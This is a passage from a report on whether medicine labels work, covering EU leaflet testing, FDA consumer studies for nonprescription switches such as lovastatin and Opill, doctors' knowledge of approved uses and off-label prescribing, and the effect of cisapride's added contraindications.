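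The usual response when people misuse a drug is to add a warning, and a well-designed warning can work. In a test of several alcohol warnings for acetaminophen (paracetamol), people best remembered one in red print that explicitly stated the danger. But Catlin and Brass point out that researchers often recommend new warnings without testing them, and that every addition makes the label longer and more complex. They add that emphasising one warning may draw attention away from the others, though they do not estimate the size of this risk. A study that tests only the new warning would not detect this effect.

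Health professionals told the Reagan-Udall Foundation that long lists of side effects can also make patients panic and want to stop their treatment without asking anyone. The professionals wanted the papers to focus on common risks that patients can do something about.

### How the EU tests leaflets

European law has stricter testing requirements for prescription leaflets than American law does. To sell a medicine in the EU, a company must show that its package leaflet reflects consultation with the kinds of patients who will use it. The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes the usual method. After a pilot with a few people, an interviewer tests the leaflet with ten participants individually, asking each roughly 12 to 15 questions about its most important messages. Participants must find the relevant passage and then explain it in their own words. The company revises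 the leaflet if necessary and repeats the test with ten more people.

A leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find each piece of information and 90% of those who find it understand it. Together, these thresholds require 81% of participants to do both, or in practice 16 of the 20. A leaflet can therefore pass even when a fifth of participants fail to find or understand an important warning. A sample of 20 is also too small for a precise estimate. If 16 people succeed, the true rate among all patients could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%. Under the guideline, the interviews are mainly a way to find and fix faults in the text, and small rounds suit that purpose.

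The test does not show whether patients at home would open the leaflet unprompted or notice a problem that nobody has mentioned, because participants are asked to read it and each question tells them what to look for. It also does not show whether people can tell if a contraindication applies to them, because the interviewer asks about the leaflet, not about the participant's own illnesses and medicines. FDA's self-selection and actual-use studies of nonprescription drugs are meant to test this.

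### Plans for reform

FDA wants to replace the current American leaflets for prescription drugs with a single page. FDA's *Medication Guides*, a rule proposed in 2023, would require companies to write a "Patient Medication Information" sheet with standard format and content for drugs that patients take outside hospital. FDA would have to approve each sheet. Progress has been slow, and HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed the rule among long-term actions, with a final version projected for July 2026.

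A one-page summary was among the improvements people in the American poll most wanted, and it would reduce the problem of length. But the rule covers only prescription drugs, so it would not change the Drug Facts panel.

The EU's plans focus on whether leaflets are printed or electronic. In April 2023 the European Commission proposed letting each member state choose paper leaflets, electronic ones or both. Patients would have a right to a free printed copy where the leaflet is only electronic. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the wider reform of medicines law in December 2025. An electronic leaflet can use larger type and companies can update it immediately, but patients first have to open it. In the American poll, 67% said they would probably scan a QR code for more information about their medicine, but only a third had ever scanned one on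 a medicine.

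## Does understanding a medicine label predict correct use?

To sell a prescription drug over the counter in the United States, a company must persuade FDA that people can use it safely with only the label to guide them. FDA may ask for up to three kinds of consumer study, and their results often differ. For some drugs, almost everyone answered questions about the label correctly, but a large share of people still chose the drug when the label ruled it out for them.

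### FDA's three kinds of study

| Study | Who takes part | What researchers ask or observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label comprehension | The general public, whether or not they want the drug, including people with weak reading skills | What the label says, often through questions about imaginary people |
| Self-selection | People who might want the drug, sometimes with extra recruits who should not take it | Whether the drug is right for the participant |
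| Actual use | People who decide to buy the drug in a simulated shop | Whether they choose correctly, follow the directions and stop when they should |

FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) includes a sample question about Sally, who is pregnant and wants to take Drug X. Participants look at the label and say whether this is okay. A guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the interviewer also asks why. FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick it because it sounds responsible.

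Before the study starts, the company picks the messages that matter most for safety and sets a target comprehension rate for each. The label passes only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for each rate is above its target. This interval is the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well, and it is wider for smaller studies, so they need a higher score to pass. With a target of 85%, a label fails if 90 out of 100 people answer correctly, because the interval starts at about 83%. If 360 out of 400 people answer correctly, the rate is still 90%, but the label passes because the interval starts at about 87%.

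FDA warns in its guidance that label comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior", and it tells companies not to ask study participants how they intend to behave. If a company needs to know how people will use the medicine at home, FDA recommends an actual use study.

FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends that researchers ask participants "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" before taking a medical history, because a question about diabetes would alert a diabetic to the label's warning about it. The researchers then check the answer against the history, and sometimes against a blood test or physical exam. The same confidence interval rule applies.

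Some apparent mistakes can count as correct if the company defined the exception in advance. In FDA's example, a 54-year-old chooses a drug labelled for people 55 and over, knows the rule, and explains that they will turn 55 within a month. FDA's caution about the limits of self-selection studies is slightly milder than its caution about comprehension. It says a self-selection decision is "not necessarily predictive" of whether someone will use the drug, or use it correctly.

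In actual use studies, which come closest to ordinary life, participants report in diaries or surveys what they did at home. Catlin and Brass warn that even these results may be too favourable, because people who know they are being studied may follow the label more carefully than usual.

The three kinds of study usually recruit different people, which may partly explain differences between their results. Someone who has come to buy a drug may interpret its exclusions more leniently than a passer-by answering questions about Sally.

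### Results for omeprazole and lovastatin

Omeprazole reduces stomach acid, and the FDA allows its sale without a prescription for frequent heartburn. Lovastatin lowers cholesterol, and its manufacturer, Merck, repeatedly failed to get permission to sell it over the counter (OTC) under the brand name Mevacor. Most of the results below come from Catlin and Brass's review. The figure for follow-up tests comes from *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch*, a news report in The Hospitalist on a 2005 hearing.

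| | Omeprazole | Lovastatin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding single messages | 95% knew that the dose was one tablet, and 91% knew to take it for 14 days in a row | Over 90% understood the condition treated, the dose and how often to take it, and about 90% understood warnings such as those on pregnancy and liver disease |
| Choosing the drug | 19% of participants failed at least one of the label's six criteria | Of 209 people who thought they could start at once, 3 met every criterion |
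| Using the drug | 21% did not follow the regimen, and 5% took more doses than recommended | 63% of users had the follow-up cholesterol test that the label advised |

*Self-selection and use patterns of over-the-counter omeprazole for frequent heartburn* (Fendrick, Shaw and colleagues, 2004) is much more positive. It describes interviews with 1,999 people with heartburn in five American shopping malls, of whom 866 bought the drug and 758 returned diaries. More than 90% of participants had heartburn on at least two days a week, and only 3% took more than 14 doses without consulting a doctor. The researchers, funded by Procter & Gamble, concluded that consumers had chosen accurately.

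The 19% in the table appears to come from the same trial. If so, the two readings differ mainly because one is based on how often people had heartburn and the other on whether they met all six criteria. The stricter count is a better test of whether people followed the label, but a weak measure of harm. Catlin and Brass point out that most small deviations affect neither safety nor effectiveness. These people also had guidance besides the label, since 75% were in contact with a doctor about their heartburn before, during or soon after the study.

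The lovastatin figure of 3 out of 209 probably describes what people said in an interview, before anyone had taken a tablet. Catlin and Brass attribute it to an actual use study, but an FDA summary gives the same figure, 1%, as a result of the label comprehension study. Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the sale, quoted the summary to FDA's advisers in his *Testimony on Public Health Dangers of Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Lovastatin (Mevacor)*. Fox News' *FDA panel debates OTC cholesterol drug safety* also attributes the figure to the comprehension study.

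Merck and its partner Johnson & Johnson also ran an actual use study, with 3,316 people in 14 shopping malls. According to Fox News, only 10% of those who took the drug met the label's criteria. Merck put the share of appropriate users at 55%, because it also counted people who did not meet the criteria but said they had talked to their doctor. Merck's count is a reasonable estimate of how many people had some medical support for their choice, but it cannot show whether the label worked by itself, which FDA needed to know. Wolfe quotes an FDA reviewer who found that only 68 of the 484 users who initially chose correctly had done so without a doctor's input.

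FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 against the sale. Most accepted that the dose was safe and effective. Their main doubt was whether people could tell if they should take it.

### Why several easy criteria make a hard decision

Comprehension studies usually score each message separately, but a buyer has to get all the relevant ones right at once. Suppose a label has six criteria and 90% of buyers judge each one correctly. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one criterion makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, the share of buyers who get all six right is

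0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53.

Only 53% of buyers would choose correctly, even though a report on any single criterion would show 90%.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a careless reader will tend to miss several criteria. The scores on the individual criteria are consistent with anywhere from 40% to 90% of buyers getting everything right. The figure would be 90% if the same 10% of buyers made all the mistakes. It would be 40% if no buyer made more than one mistake, because 60% would then make exactly one.

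This arithmetic could explain the whole omeprazole result. If 19% of people failed at least one criterion, 81% met all six. With independent errors, people would need to meet each criterion about 96.5% of the time, which is slightly better than they scored on the questions about the dose and the 14-day course. The comparison is loose because those questions were not about the six criteria. But the drop from more than 90% to 81% could happen without anyone understanding a rule and then ignoring it.

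FDA's reviewers saw the same difficulty when Merck applied again in 2007 with a redesigned lovastatin label. FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (2007) reports that many participants understood the indication and the contraindications well but struggled to combine their cholesterol numbers and risk factors into a decision. The reviewers thought this step would be hard to convey however well Merck designed the label.

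Even so, a label that scores 90% on each of six criteria cannot fall to 1% through arithmetic alone. The gap is partly due to which people the 1% counts.

### Whose decisions does a percentage count?

FDA's 2013 guidance sorts participants into four groups by whether they chose the drug and whether they should have. The numbers below are for a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a condition that rules out the drug.

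| | Should take the drug | Should not take the drug | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to take it | A = 855 | B = 60 | 915 |
| Chose not to take it | C = 45 | D = 40 | 85 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The guidance describes three ways to calculate a success rate from such a table:

- Among all participants, (A + D) / (A + B + C + D) = 895 / 1,000, so 89.5% chose correctly.
- Among people who chose the drug, A / (A + B) = 855 / 915, so 93% chose correctly.
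- Among people who should not take the drug, D / (B + D) = 40 / 100, so 40% chose correctly.

This study would meet a target of 85% for all participants, because the lower limit of the confidence interval is above 87%. Yet six in ten of the people the drug could harm would take it. Their errors have little effect on the overall rate because they are only a tenth of the sample. FDA therefore asks companies to choose their main measure in advance, and suggests recruiting extra people with contraindications where necessary.

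The 1% for lovastatin is the rate among people who said they could start the drug right away. It leaves out everyone who correctly said no, so it does not mean that only 1% of people understood the label. This rate tends to be low when few people in the sample qualify for the drug. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 people qualify and all of them say yes, but 98 of the other 980 (10%) also say yes. About 90% of the whole group have chosen correctly, but only 20 of the 118 people who said yes, or 17%, should take the drug.

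Merck's next trial shows a similar contrast with real data. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* reports that, of 662 people who saw one version of the new label, 439 correctly decided that the drug was not for them and 34 correctly decided that it was, so 71.5% decided correctly. But Wolfe's 2007 *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* cites an FDA medical officer's analysis of the same trial, in which 75% of the people who decided on their own to buy the drug were unsuitable for it.

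Merck could fairly say that most people had judged correctly, as could Wolfe that most buyers had not. Wolfe's measure has a weakness, because whether people buy also depends on things like price or the needs of someone else at home. For this reason, FDA's later guidance says that purchase decisions are not a reliable substitute for self-selection data. But a wrong decision is most likely to harm buyers. Almost a third of would-be buyers who already took another cholesterol drug said they would add lovastatin to it, which may increase the risk of muscle damage. The advisers again voted against the sale, by 10 to 2 with one abstention.

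### Understanding the label is not enough

A person can understand the lovastatin label and still be unable to apply it. Under the 2005 version, the drug was for men aged 45 or older and women aged 55 or older who had an LDL ("bad") cholesterol level between 130 and 170 milligrams per decilitre and other risk factors for heart disease. In the actual use study, a third of users did not know their LDL level at the first visit, so they could not tell whether they met the LDL requirement, however clearly the label was worded.

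Exclusions are easier to apply when people already know the relevant fact about themselves. In 2023 FDA approved Opill, a daily contraceptive pill containing the hormone norgestrel, for sale without a prescription. The pill may make some breast cancers grow or come back, so the label tells people who have or have had breast cancer not to use it. The company tested this warning on 206 such people, and 95% (confidence interval 91% to 97%) correctly decided that the pill was not for them, according to *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), an FDA official's explanation of the approval. The lower limit is just above 90%, the typical target for the most important measures (FDA, 2023).

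That is far better than any of the lovastatin results. The participants had only one exclusion to apply, and they were unlikely to have forgotten a cancer diagnosis. *Evaluation of consumer self-selection*, by Sober, Bradford and colleagues, makes clear that the choice was also hypothetical. In the separate actual use study, three people with a history of cancers sensitive to this kind of hormone chose the pill. The researchers did not let them buy it, but an ordinary shop would not have that safeguard.

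A recent statin trial instead used software to combine the criteria. Participants entered their medical details, blood pressure and cholesterol results into a web app, which assessed their eligibility for rosuvastatin, another cholesterol drug. Cleveland Clinic (2024), which led the trial, reports that 1,196 people used the app and that more than 90% of their selections matched a clinician's assessment. Among those who went on to six months of treatment, 98% used the drug correctly.

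These figures are not directly comparable with Merck's. Cleveland Clinic's *Web app enables safe effective nonprescription statin use* explains that the trial focused on people who were likely to be suitable for a statin. Fewer of them could therefore choose the drug wrongly. But a participant who entered accurate numbers could get the right answer without knowing the cut-offs, so correct selection does not always depend on understanding every criterion.

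### Do people who understand more make fewer mistakes?

The lovastatin studies do not rule out a link between comprehension and use. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 out of 1,000 people understand a label. If 20% of them misuse the drug, compared with 50% of the other 100, then 180 of the 230 misusers understood the label, even though people who understood it were less likely to misuse the drug.

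Only 77% of these people use the drug correctly, so the 90% comprehension score overstates correct use. Almost four in five of those who misuse it understand the label, but people who understand the label are less than half as likely to misuse the drug as people who don't. A comprehension score can overstate correct use even when understanding and correct use are strongly related, and researchers can only tell how strongly by measuring both in the same people.

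Catlin and Brass describe a study of acetaminophen that comes closest to testing whether understanding a label predicts correct use. Acetaminophen is in many painkillers and cold remedies, so people can take too much by using two products at once, and an overdose can damage the liver. Only about 24% of people in the study who used such products knew both that theirs contained acetaminophen and that they should not combine it with another that did. The participants then kept diaries, and those who lacked either piece of knowledge were more likely to depart from the label's directions.

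The study measured what people already knew, not how well they could answer with the label in hand. It also cannot show that knowledge caused the better behaviour, since cautious people may both learn more about their medicines and take them more carefully. An experiment that Catlin and Brass cite gives some support for a causal link. When researchers added an icon marking acetaminophen as an ingredient, people made fewer dosing errors from combining two products, and the effect was larger among those with limited literacy. The situations were hypothetical, so the experiment shows that clearer information can change decisions, but not how much it would change what people actually take.

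Other people see the label but give it little weight. In one study of H2 blockers, an older type of heartburn drug, 54% of buyers did not meet the criteria on the label. In a study of the same type of drug, 68% of participants said the label had little or no influence on their decision. Catlin and Brass also report that some people believe they can choose their own dose whatever the directions say, and that this belief is associated with exceeding the limit for common nonprescription drugs. Stating the limit more clearly would probably have little effect on someone who already knows it and thinks it is only advice.

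The company ran all three kinds of study on Opill, which gave it a chance to compare understanding with behaviour. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes video interviews with 703 people aged 11 to 50 about 14 main messages. More than 90% understood that they should take the pill every day and at the same time each day. The company combined this study with the breast cancer test, so some people both answered questions about the label and decided whether the pill was right for them. But only about ten of the 206 people with a history of breast cancer chose wrongly, too few to show whether misunderstanding was the reason.

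The results for actual use looked similar at first. In *Evaluation of adherence to a daily progestin-only pill*, Laurora, Henrie and colleagues followed 883 people for up to 24 weeks, and 747 (85%) reported taking the pill on at least 85% of days. FDA then noticed that 30% of participants had reported taking more tablets than the researchers had given them. Of the rest, 39% had reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day.

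Murry thinks most of these people were over-reporting. She suggests that the electronic diary's design, its excessive and confusing prompts, or financial incentives may have caused this, although neither the company nor FDA's inspectors found a definite cause. Whatever the reason, the study could not reliably show how many people took the pill every day.

With the behavioural data in doubt, Murry took some reassurance from the comprehension results, although FDA itself warns that such results do not predict behaviour. They were only part of the case for approval. Murry also relied on the pill's good safety record and on evidence that it would prevent more pregnancies than condoms or spermicides, and FDA's advisers had unanimously judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. Someone who does not know to take the pill every day will probably not do so, and the comprehension results made this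 cause of failure less likely. They could not show how many people would know to take it every day and still forget.

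## Do doctors prescribe off-label because they do not know the label?

Doctors are trained, choose medicines for other people and may lawfully depart from the label. In these ways, they are more like a company choosing an AI model for a product than people buying heartburn tablets are. They often depart from the label. A clearer label could help those who do so by mistake, but would do little for those who already know what it says.

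### How common is off-label prescribing?

The most widely quoted estimate, that 21% of prescriptions are off-label, comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which matched 160 common drugs with the diagnoses they were prescribed for, using American data from 2001. Of an estimated 725 million prescriptions, 150 million were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2006). About 15% of all the prescriptions were therefore both off-label and poorly supported.

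Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million prescriptions that American households reported between 2016 and 2021. They found that 25% of prescriptions were off-label if an approved use could match any of the patient's conditions, and 44% were off-label if it had to match the condition the drug was prescribed for. For example, a prescription of the antidepressant trazodone for insomnia, given to a patient who also has depression, would count as on-label by the first measure and off-label by the second.

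The table adds figures for three specialties. The psychiatric figure comes from *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* (Vijay, Becker and Ross, 2018). The range for children comes from a review, *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*. The cancer figure comes from a study that Blankart and Lichtenberg cite.

| Drugs or patients | Years | Off-label share |
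| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 common drugs, US office doctors | 2001 | 21% of prescriptions |
| US outpatients, broad measure | 2016–2021 | 25% of prescriptions |
| US outpatients, narrow measure | 2016–2021 | 44% of prescriptions |
| US cancer drugs | 1997–2007 | 41% of use |
| US psychiatric visits | 2012–2013 | 13% of visits |
| Children in several countries | Studies from 2012–2022 | 3% to 94% of prescriptions |

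The psychiatric figure is low partly because Vijay and colleagues counted conservatively. They included only visits with a single diagnosis, and they counted a visit as on-label if even one of the prescribed drugs was approved for that diagnosis. The highest figure for children comes from a newborn intensive care unit in Ireland, where doctors have few drugs tested in such patients.

"Little or no support" also covers a wide range of cases. Vijay and colleagues cite a study of antidepressants in primary care in which 84% of off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence for the use. In 45%, no drug of the same class had strong evidence either, so in many of the others, another drug in the class probably did. Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes for the website Science-Based Medicine, adds that giving a child a drug tested only in adults can count as unsupported, even when the label lists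 the child's disease.

### What is known about harm?

Surveys of patients give only weak evidence that off-label prescribing causes harm. Blankart and Lichtenberg estimate that people whose prescriptions were all on-label were 3.4 percentage points less likely to report a limitation on their activities than people whose prescriptions were all off-label. They adjusted for 477 medical conditions but not for their severity. Doctors may prescribe off-label when a patient is very ill and on-label drugs have failed, so poor health could be a cause of off-label use as well as a result. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* cites a review that found no good evidence on whether off-label use leads to more adverse reactions in children, although some earlier studies had suggested that it does.

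Randomised trials of particular uses are more convincing. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, describe how doctors began prescribing hormone replacement therapy, approved for symptoms of menopause, to prevent heart disease. Observational studies had suggested it would work. A randomised trial then found that it increased both heart disease and breast cancer. In another trial, low-dose aspirin for healthy older people caused more major bleeding with no net benefit. A doctor who knew both labels could have made the same choices, because the error was about the evidence.

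### Do doctors know which uses FDA has approved?

The main study of this question is *U.S. physician knowledge of the FDA-approved indications and evidence base* (Chen, Wynia and colleagues, 2009), a postal survey sent to a random national sample of 599 primary care doctors and 600 psychiatrists between November 2007 and August 2008. Each doctor saw 14 pairs of a drug and a condition, such as gabapentin for diabetic neuropathy (nerve damage from diabetes), and had to say whether FDA had approved that use. The pairs included approved uses, well-supported off-label uses, and off-label uses with uncertain or no support. There were 22 pairs in all, according to UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* (2009), a press release from one of the researchers' universities, so not every doctor saw the same list.

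The adjusted response rate was 47%, and those who replied were similar to those who did not. Fierce Pharma's *Lack of knowledge fuels off label prescribing* reports 457 completed surveys.

On average, doctors got 55% of the pairs right. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%. The average rose only to 60% for drugs the doctor had prescribed in the previous year.

But the doctors were more likely to believe that FDA had approved a use when the evidence for it was stronger. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Some of this correlation may reflect correct knowledge of the labels, since approved uses tend to have good evidence. It also fits the idea that many doctors don't remember labels and infer approval from how well they think a drug works.

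That habit can produce harmless errors. Novella calls gabapentin for diabetic neuropathy one of the easiest mistakes to make, because the FDA had approved the drug for a different kind of nerve pain and there is strong evidence that it also helps with diabetic neuropathy. A doctor who got the question wrong could still be treating patients well.

More worryingly, 41% of doctors believed that FDA had approved at least one use with uncertain or no supporting evidence. Each doctor judged several such uses, so the error rate for each use may be lower than 41%. Small error rates add up, as they do across the separate criteria on a nonprescription label. A doctor with an independent 10% chance of error on each of five poorly supported uses would have a 41% chance of making at least one mistake.

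UChicago Medicine reports that, in many cases, doctors who had prescribed a drug for an unapproved use were more likely than other doctors to think the FDA had approved that use. The table gives two of its examples and a third from O'Reilly (2009), *Physicians know FDA-OK'd uses for drugs half the time*.

| Drug and unapproved use | All respondents who thought it approved | Prescribers for that use who thought it approved |
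| --- | --- | --- |
| Lorazepam for chronic anxiety | 26% | 33% |
| Quetiapine for dementia with agitation | 13% | 19% |
| Budesonide for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Not given | 51% (primary care doctors only) |

Quetiapine is the most serious case because its label already carried a boxed warning about elderly patients with dementia, as The New York Times' *Disparities* noted at the time.

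Doctors were slightly more accurate about drugs they prescribed, but more often wrong about the off-label uses they prescribed them for. Both would happen if doctors tend to assume that the FDA has approved whatever they do regularly, since they would then be right about the labeled uses and wrong about the others.

### Why the survey cannot show that ignorance is the cause

Chen and colleagues measured belief and prescribing at the same time, so they could not tell which came first. A doctor might prescribe lorazepam for chronic anxiety because she thinks the FDA approved it for that use. But the prescribing might instead have caused the belief, if she learned the practice from a senior colleague, followed it for years and came to assume that something so routine must be on the label.

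Marketing could also have caused both the off-label prescribing and the mistaken belief about the label. Jerome Avorn, a drug researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital, told O'Reilly that he blamed industry marketing for doctors' confusion about labels and evidence. A sales visit could persuade a doctor to prescribe a drug for an off-label use and also leave the impression that FDA had approved that use. Correcting that impression later might not change the doctor's prescribing if the doctor now thinks the drug works.

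In their press release, the researchers claim only that mistaken beliefs "might" drive some off-label prescribing. Even for quetiapine, 81% of the doctors who prescribed it for dementia did not mistakenly believe it was approved for that use. Some may have been unsure, but a false belief in approval cannot explain their prescribing.

### Doctors who depart from the label knowingly

Off-label prescribing is informed if the doctor knows that the label omits the use, and uninformed otherwise. Surveys that ask doctors how often they prescribe off-label mostly measure informed use, because doctors can report only the off-label prescribing they are aware of.

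By that measure, informed use is common. *What influences healthcare providers' prescribing decisions?* (Price, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 2,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted for FDA. In the survey, 63% said they prescribed off-label sometimes or often, and more than 80% said FDA approval for the specific use was somewhat or very important to them. At least 43% must therefore have said both, so many prescribers seem to treat approval as one consideration among several. Specialists reported off-label prescribing most often, though they may also be better at recognising it. Response rates were only 3% to 6%, so these percentages are rough even after weighting.

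FDA researchers and a contractor also interviewed 35 cancer specialists and 35 primary care doctors. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (Chansky, Price and colleagues, 2022) reports that 63 of the 70 prescribed off-label. One doctor distinguished off-label uses that are standard care from "when you're just going rogue".

The interviews and other studies suggest several reasons why doctors knowingly depart from the label. Some patients have run out of alternatives, which was the most common justification given by interviewed doctors who had seen unfavourable data about an off-label use and gone ahead. Doctors also substitute one drug for a similar one. FDA has approved escitalopram for generalised anxiety disorder but not citalopram, which is chemically almost the same, and Vijay and colleagues suggest that such a substitution may be justifiable.

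Sometimes a label omits a use that newer evidence supports, such as metformin for prediabetes. In oncology, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends some off-label uses and grades the evidence for each, so *Outdated Prescription Drug Labeling* could compare the network's list with the labels of cancer drugs approved between 1999 and 2011.

Trazodone shows why a label can stay out of date. FDA approved it for depression in 1981, but Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million American prescriptions in 2019 were off-label, mostly for insomnia. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against the drug for insomnia, while two systematic reviews concluded that it works. A trial of the kind FDA requires typically costs about $19 million, a tenth of what Americans spent on trazodone for insomnia in 2019. But the drug is now generic, and a manufacturer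 that paid for a trial would lose sales if it failed and might attract new competitors if it succeeded. Doctors can therefore infer very little from the missing indication about whether trazodone helps people sleep.

Finally, 86% of physicians in the national survey said colleagues influenced their decisions about drugs. More than half of the doctors interviewed had learned about off-label uses from journals, and almost half mentioned colleagues, electronic references or conferences.

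The label seems to have less influence. G. Caleb Alexander, a researcher on the 2009 survey, told O'Reilly that FDA labelling is not the main source that guides prescribing. In *Primary Care Physicians' Use of FDA-Approved Prescription Drug Labels*, Sullivan, O'Donoghue and Aikin (2014) asked 500 doctors to review an interactive label for an invented drug. About 21% opened nothing beyond the contents page. Among doctors asked about the drug as a painkiller, those who spent longer on the warnings were less inclined to prescribe it (correlation −0.39). The warnings may have put them off, or doctors who already had doubts may have read them more closely.

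### Knowing the label without knowing the evidence

A doctor can know that a use is off-label without knowing that studies have found it ineffective or harmful. Chansky and colleagues interviewed off-label prescribers, and about two-thirds of them had never seen unfavourable data about an off-label use.

The researchers then showed all 70 doctors a short report in favour of using imiquimod, a skin cream, before surgery for an early form of melanoma. Each doctor read it with three different disclosures, in random order. All three stated that FDA had not approved the use. The vaguest added that other results "may not support" the report's conclusions, and slightly fewer than half of the doctors who read it said they would not prescribe the cream or were less likely to. The most specific gave the recurrence rate and the share of patients who dropped out because of side effects, and more than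 three-quarters responded the same way.

The statement about approval never changed, so the difference must have come from what the doctors learned about the evidence. However, the drug was outside their usual practice, and they were only saying what they would do.

A randomised study with a hypothetical fish oil product had a similar result. Geisel School of Medicine's *New research examines how drug promotion rules impact physician prescribing practices* reports that 37% of doctors endorsed an unproven claim about heart disease when it came with standard disclaimers, compared with 21% when it came with an explanation of the evidence.

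Doctors also misunderstand what approval means. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. docs know scarily little about the FDA process for new drugs* describes a survey in which 73% wrongly believed that an approved drug must be about as effective as other approved drugs, when FDA may require only that it beat a placebo. In a more recent survey of 509 doctors, which UCSF Health reported in 2024, only 41% said they had at least a moderate understanding of how FDA approves drugs. A doctor who wrongly thinks a use is approved may therefore also overestimate what approval would imply about the drug's effectiveness.

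### How much off-label use could a clearer label prevent?

The quetiapine figures allow a rough estimate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 doctors, 400 have prescribed the drug for dementia. If 13% of all the doctors and 19% of the prescribers think the FDA has approved this use, the numbers are as follows.

| | Prescribed it | Did not prescribe it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thought the use was approved | 76 | 54 | 130 |
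| Did not think so | 324 | 546 | 870 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the doctors who were mistaken about the label, 58% prescribed the drug, compared with 37% of the others. If the mistake caused the whole difference, a perfectly understood label would bring the mistaken doctors' rate down to 37%. In a hypothetical group of 400 prescribers, 76 of them mistaken, the 76 would fall to 48 and the total to 372, a drop of 7%. The same calculation for lorazepam gives about 9%. Scaling the group up or down does not change either percentage.

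These estimates are probably too high if prescribing or marketing also creates false beliefs. They could be too low if mistaken doctors each write more prescriptions, because the calculation counts doctors rather than prescriptions. Two drugs also cannot represent all off-label use, and the effect could be larger for budesonide, since half of its primary care prescribers were mistaken. Still, teaching doctors which uses are approved would probably prevent only a modest share of off-label prescribing, and some of the prescriptions prevented would be good treatment, such as gabapentin for diabetic neuropathy.

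A label that also explained the evidence might influence prescribing more. FDA can already require the indications section to say that evidence is lacking for a common unlisted use, and the imiquimod interviews suggest that specific results would persuade doctors more than a general caution. Including those results would help with uses that did poorly in studies, provided that doctors read the label. For a use like trazodone for insomnia, someone would first have to pay for a trial large enough to settle whether it works.

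## What happens to prescribing when a contraindication or warning is added?

When a regulator adds a contraindication or warning to the label of a drug already on sale, researchers can compare prescribing before and after the change. This tests the label's influence more directly than asking doctors what they remember of it. The best-known case is cisapride, a heartburn drug that the FDA approved in 1993 and Janssen sold as Propulsid.

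### Cisapride's new contraindications

Cisapride can lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and reset electrically, and this can cause a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. Certain illnesses and other drugs raise the risk. For example, some antibiotics and antifungals block the liver enzyme that breaks cisapride down, so it builds up in the blood. FDA (1998) counted 38 reported deaths between 1993 and 1998, though it could not directly link them to the drug.

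Cisapride's label already warned about some drug combinations, and in June 1998 a longer boxed warning and a letter to doctors extended the list. Janssen's *Important Safety and Efficacy Information* (1998) listed nine drugs that raise cisapride levels and that patients must not take with it. It also ruled out cisapride for people with kidney failure, respiratory failure or a history of any of several heart conditions, and for people taking various antidepressants, antipsychotics and heart-rhythm drugs. The letter said its drug lists were "not comprehensive". A doctor could check a prescription against the nine names, but applying the other restrictions required the patient's full history and some knowledge of which other drugs affect the heart.

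Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared the year before the change with the year after it, using records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of cisapride users who had a contraindication fell from 26% to 24% at one organisation, from 30% to 28% at the other, and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. The reductions were also minor among patients who started cisapride after the change, which is more surprising because their doctors had no established treatment to interrupt. The researchers concluded that FDA's action had "no material effect" on contraindicated use.

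In early 2000, FDA told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and to perform an electrocardiogram first (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). By then the agency had 341 reports of heart rhythm abnormalities, including 80 deaths. *Postmarketing reports of QT prolongation and ventricular arrhythmia in association with cisapride* (Wysowski, Corken and colleagues, 2001) reported that most of these patients had other illnesses or took other drugs that raised their risk. In March, Janssen decided in consultation with the agency to end general sales. FDA (2000) noted that several label revisions had not made the risk acceptable. Only patients who met set criteria could still get the drug.

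### Why did other studies find larger drops?

*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (Guo, Jones and colleagues, 2000) reported a more favourable result from the records of 38,757 American patients. The researchers measured how often a cisapride prescription overlapped with one for a contraindicated drug. After they adjusted for the season, since doctors prescribe more antibiotics in winter, the proportion that overlapped fell by 15% after a warning in October 1995 and by a further 30% after another in June 1998. An earlier warning, in February 1995, had no significant effect. One of the researchers worked for Janssen.

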